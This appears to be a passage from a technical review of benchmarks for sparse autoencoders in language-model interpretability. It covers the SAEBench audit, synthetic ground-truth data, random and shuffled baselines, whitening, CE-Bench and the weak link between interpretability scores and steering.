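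Chanin then tracked the scores of four autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Most scores rose. TPP rose at N = 10 but fell for all four when N was 50 or more. SCR at N = 10 fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

Chanin takes a score that falls during training as a sign of a bad test, since the test would favour a barely trained autoencoder. This assumes that training improves the latents. But the autoencoders had an L0 of 50 or 100 on layer 12 of Gemma, and earlier work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the best L0 for that layer at about 200 and predicted mixed features below it. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a real worsening of the latents, so a falling score alone is not enough to reject a test.

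To be useful in practice, the tests must distinguish similar autoencoders, because most proposed improvements are small. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, with three seeds each, that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. Chanin then divided the variance in each of 34 scores into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during training. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven scores. Pure noise would exceed that 20% level less than once in a thousand tries. With SCR or TPP at N = 10, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds.

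The audit describes four of the seven measures as reconstruction measures: squared error, variance explained, cosine similarity and the share of latents that ever fire. The last of these measures how many latents are live rather than reconstruction, and it separated the variants best, with 78% of its variance due to the variant. The other three had 39–40%, and they are nearly the same measurement, since variance explained is a rescaled squared error. The rest of the seven were RAVEL's disentanglement score and the larger version of sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 5. The language model's prediction loss and the KL score were below 20%.

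Different variants also scored best on different tests. The rank correlation between two scores averaged 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the similar ones.

### Checking the scores against known features

Because a steady score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin tested whether the SAEBench scores track the quality of the latents. The test used *SynthSAEBench*, a set of artificial activations with known features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed to resemble a language model's activations.

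It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. The most common feature appears in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%, and an average activation contains 34 features. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can appear only if its parent, "dog", does, and features with the same parent never appear together. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of autoencoders for language models.

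Two scores measure how well an autoencoder recovers the features. The MCC here compares decoder directions with true feature directions, using cosine similarity instead of correlation. Random directions would score about 0.15. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and combines how often the feature is present when the latent fires with how often the latent fires when the feature is present.

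No design recovered the features fully. The best, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained with labels. The features are directions in this data, so the failure must come from the autoencoders. But *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so success on this data would not guarantee success on a real model.

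Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data, using five designs at seven values of L0 each, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Chanin left out automated interpretation and RAVEL because they need real text. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC. "Covered" features are the 4,096 most common, which an autoencoder with 4,096 latents could be expected to learn.

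| Test | Smallest group | Middle group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one covered feature (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of covered features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one uncovered feature (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, covered features (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, uncovered features (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
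| SCR, covered features (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing measures disentanglement fairly well. Its score follows the MCC for features that the autoencoder could have learned and is mostly unaffected by other features. Its main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish good autoencoders from very good ones. At k = 16, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

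TPP at N = 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, had almost no correlation with the MCC. It even tracked quality better for features that the autoencoders were not expected to learn.

SCR's results are more mixed. With ten latents removed (N = 10), its correlation of 0.65 is respectable, but a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score lower. The fixed group size may explain both results. If one latent holds the whole attribute, removing ten also removes nine that hold something else, which may include information the classifier needs. An autoencoder that spreads the attribute over ten latents doesn't have this problem, so SCR could score it higher than one that isolates the attribute in a single latent.

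Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP. Further evidence against SCR is that its correlation with the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on three variations of the artificial data. Each correlation comes from only five autoencoders, so the wide range is less surprising than Chanin suggests, and the perfect autoencoder's low ranking is stronger evidence.

Two of Matryoshka autoencoders' five wins in SAEBench are on SCR and TPP, so excluding those metrics weakens the case for Matryoshka. The artificial data also support it, however, because Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 there, again with poor reconstruction.

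### Why squared error separates models but can still reward the wrong features

Squared error was the steadiest score in the audit. It differed among the four very different autoencoders by about 14 times as much as it fluctuated during training. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for the larger version of sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretation. This is unsurprising, because squared error averages over every coordinate of a huge number of activations and doesn't depend on a small set of labelled texts, a newly trained classifier or another model's output.

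Measuring reconstruction error more precisely does not make it a measure of disentanglement. On the artificial data, the autoencoders that used matching pursuit had the lowest reconstruction error but poor MCC and F1 scores. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Each choice only has to reduce the remaining error, so matching pursuit can pick a latent even when that latent's feature is absent.

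*SynthSAEBench* tested this explanation by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the same features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit explained more even though its MCC and F1 fell. More overlap gives matching pursuit more ways to build an activation from the wrong directions.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have a milder form of the problem, because they mix features when they have too few latents or too low an L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlations between the artificial features, variance explained rose and F1 fell slightly.

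The four Matryoshka variants show how results that repeat across seeds could mislead a researcher. Ranking the variants by squared error gave the same order in all three seeds, with the variant that used one nested group per step first. On the larger version of sparse probing at k = 5, the variant with two groups per step scored best in all three seeds. At least one of these metrics therefore fails to identify the variant with the best latents.

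Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, found a similar conflict on real language models. Before training, they whitened the activations, rotating and rescaling them so that all directions were uncorrelated and had equal variance. For TopK autoencoders, sparse probing with one latent rose from 0.754 to 0.809, while variance explained fell from 0.837 to 0.794. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty changed by similar amounts. The L1 autoencoders also improved greatly on SCR and TPP, while the TopK autoencoders showed no significant change on either test. The audit gives little reason to trust the L1 gains. The sparse probing result is better evidence because it held for both designs and the test is sounder.

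Whitening probably reduces reconstruction quality somewhat because it gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that some of these low-variance directions contain only noise.

### Random, shuffled and retrained autoencoders

A benchmark score is easier to interpret when compared with that of an autoencoder that has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues kept either the encoder or the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the rest. In sparse probing with five latents, these autoencoders scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starts preserved the language model's predictions about as well as a fully trained L1 autoencoder, and sometimes better. According to the audit's summary of the study, random baselines also matched trained autoencoders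 on automated interpretation and causal editing.

Chanin tried two more drastic changes on a trained autoencoder with 16,000 latents. One shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. The other replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same.

| Autoencoder | Sparse probing, k = 5 | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR, N = 10 | TPP, N = 10 |
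|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The shuffled autoencoder can't reconstruct properly, but its scores on sparse probing and automated interpretation are unchanged because both tests depend only on when latents fire. The correlation between sparse probing and the MCC therefore depends on normal training, which keeps encoder and decoder directions consistent. RAVEL and SCR detect the damage clearly. The TPP score also collapses, but this is less convincing because the trained autoencoder's TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029.

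Random weights lowered every score, so the tests respond to learning. But an autoencoder with random weights still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so most of a typical sparse probing score is not evidence of learned features. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines score closer to trained autoencoders because half of each network can still adapt to the random half.

Another check is whether retraining an autoencoder produces the same features. The audit cites a 2025 study in which Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained the same autoencoder on the same data with different seeds and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. If training always found the language model's own set of features, the runs should share many more.

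This means that a researcher can't treat the latents from one run as a complete inventory of the model's concepts, however well they score. It doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of the latents are wrong. If a language model has far more features than the autoencoder has latents, two runs could each learn a different subset of the real features.

### Interpretability and usefulness

Automated interpretation requires many calls to a language model, so some researchers have looked for a cheaper substitute. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, use 5,000 pairs of short stories, each pair about the same subject but with opposite descriptions, such as a supremely fast computer and a useless one. They average each latent over the words of each story and calculate two numbers:

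- The contrast score is the largest difference between the two stories in any latent.
- The independence score is the largest departure of any latent from its average over all the story pairs.

The benchmark score is the sum of these minus a quarter of a sparsity term, which seems to be larger when more latents are active. Across 48 autoencoders, the benchmark score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretation scores.

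That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55, and Gulko and colleagues chose the term's weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement with the same SAEBench scores. Part of the match may therefore come from L0, since automated interpretation often favours sparser codes. A single latent with an extreme value also determines each of the two numbers, so the score gives little information about the other latents. Automated interpretation is also not ground truth, so matching it does not establish disentanglement.

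Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether autoencoders with better automated interpretation scores are also better for steering. Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to a language model's activations to push its output towards a concept. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six values of L0, and steered with 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model gave each resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

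The interpretation and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the better interpretation score was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for sparse codes, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and had disappeared by an L0 of 520.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the language model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by an average of 52% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering performance and interpretability fell to about zero, possibly in part because the interpretability score comes from a random sample of latents and the selected ones are unusual.

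The weak link also fits Chanin's shuffling experiment. Automated interpretation depends on when a latent fires and steering depends on its decoder direction, so a latent with a clear description can still steer the model's output poorly. Steering also depends on how the language model uses that direction, so a poor steering score does not prove that a latent mixes several concepts.
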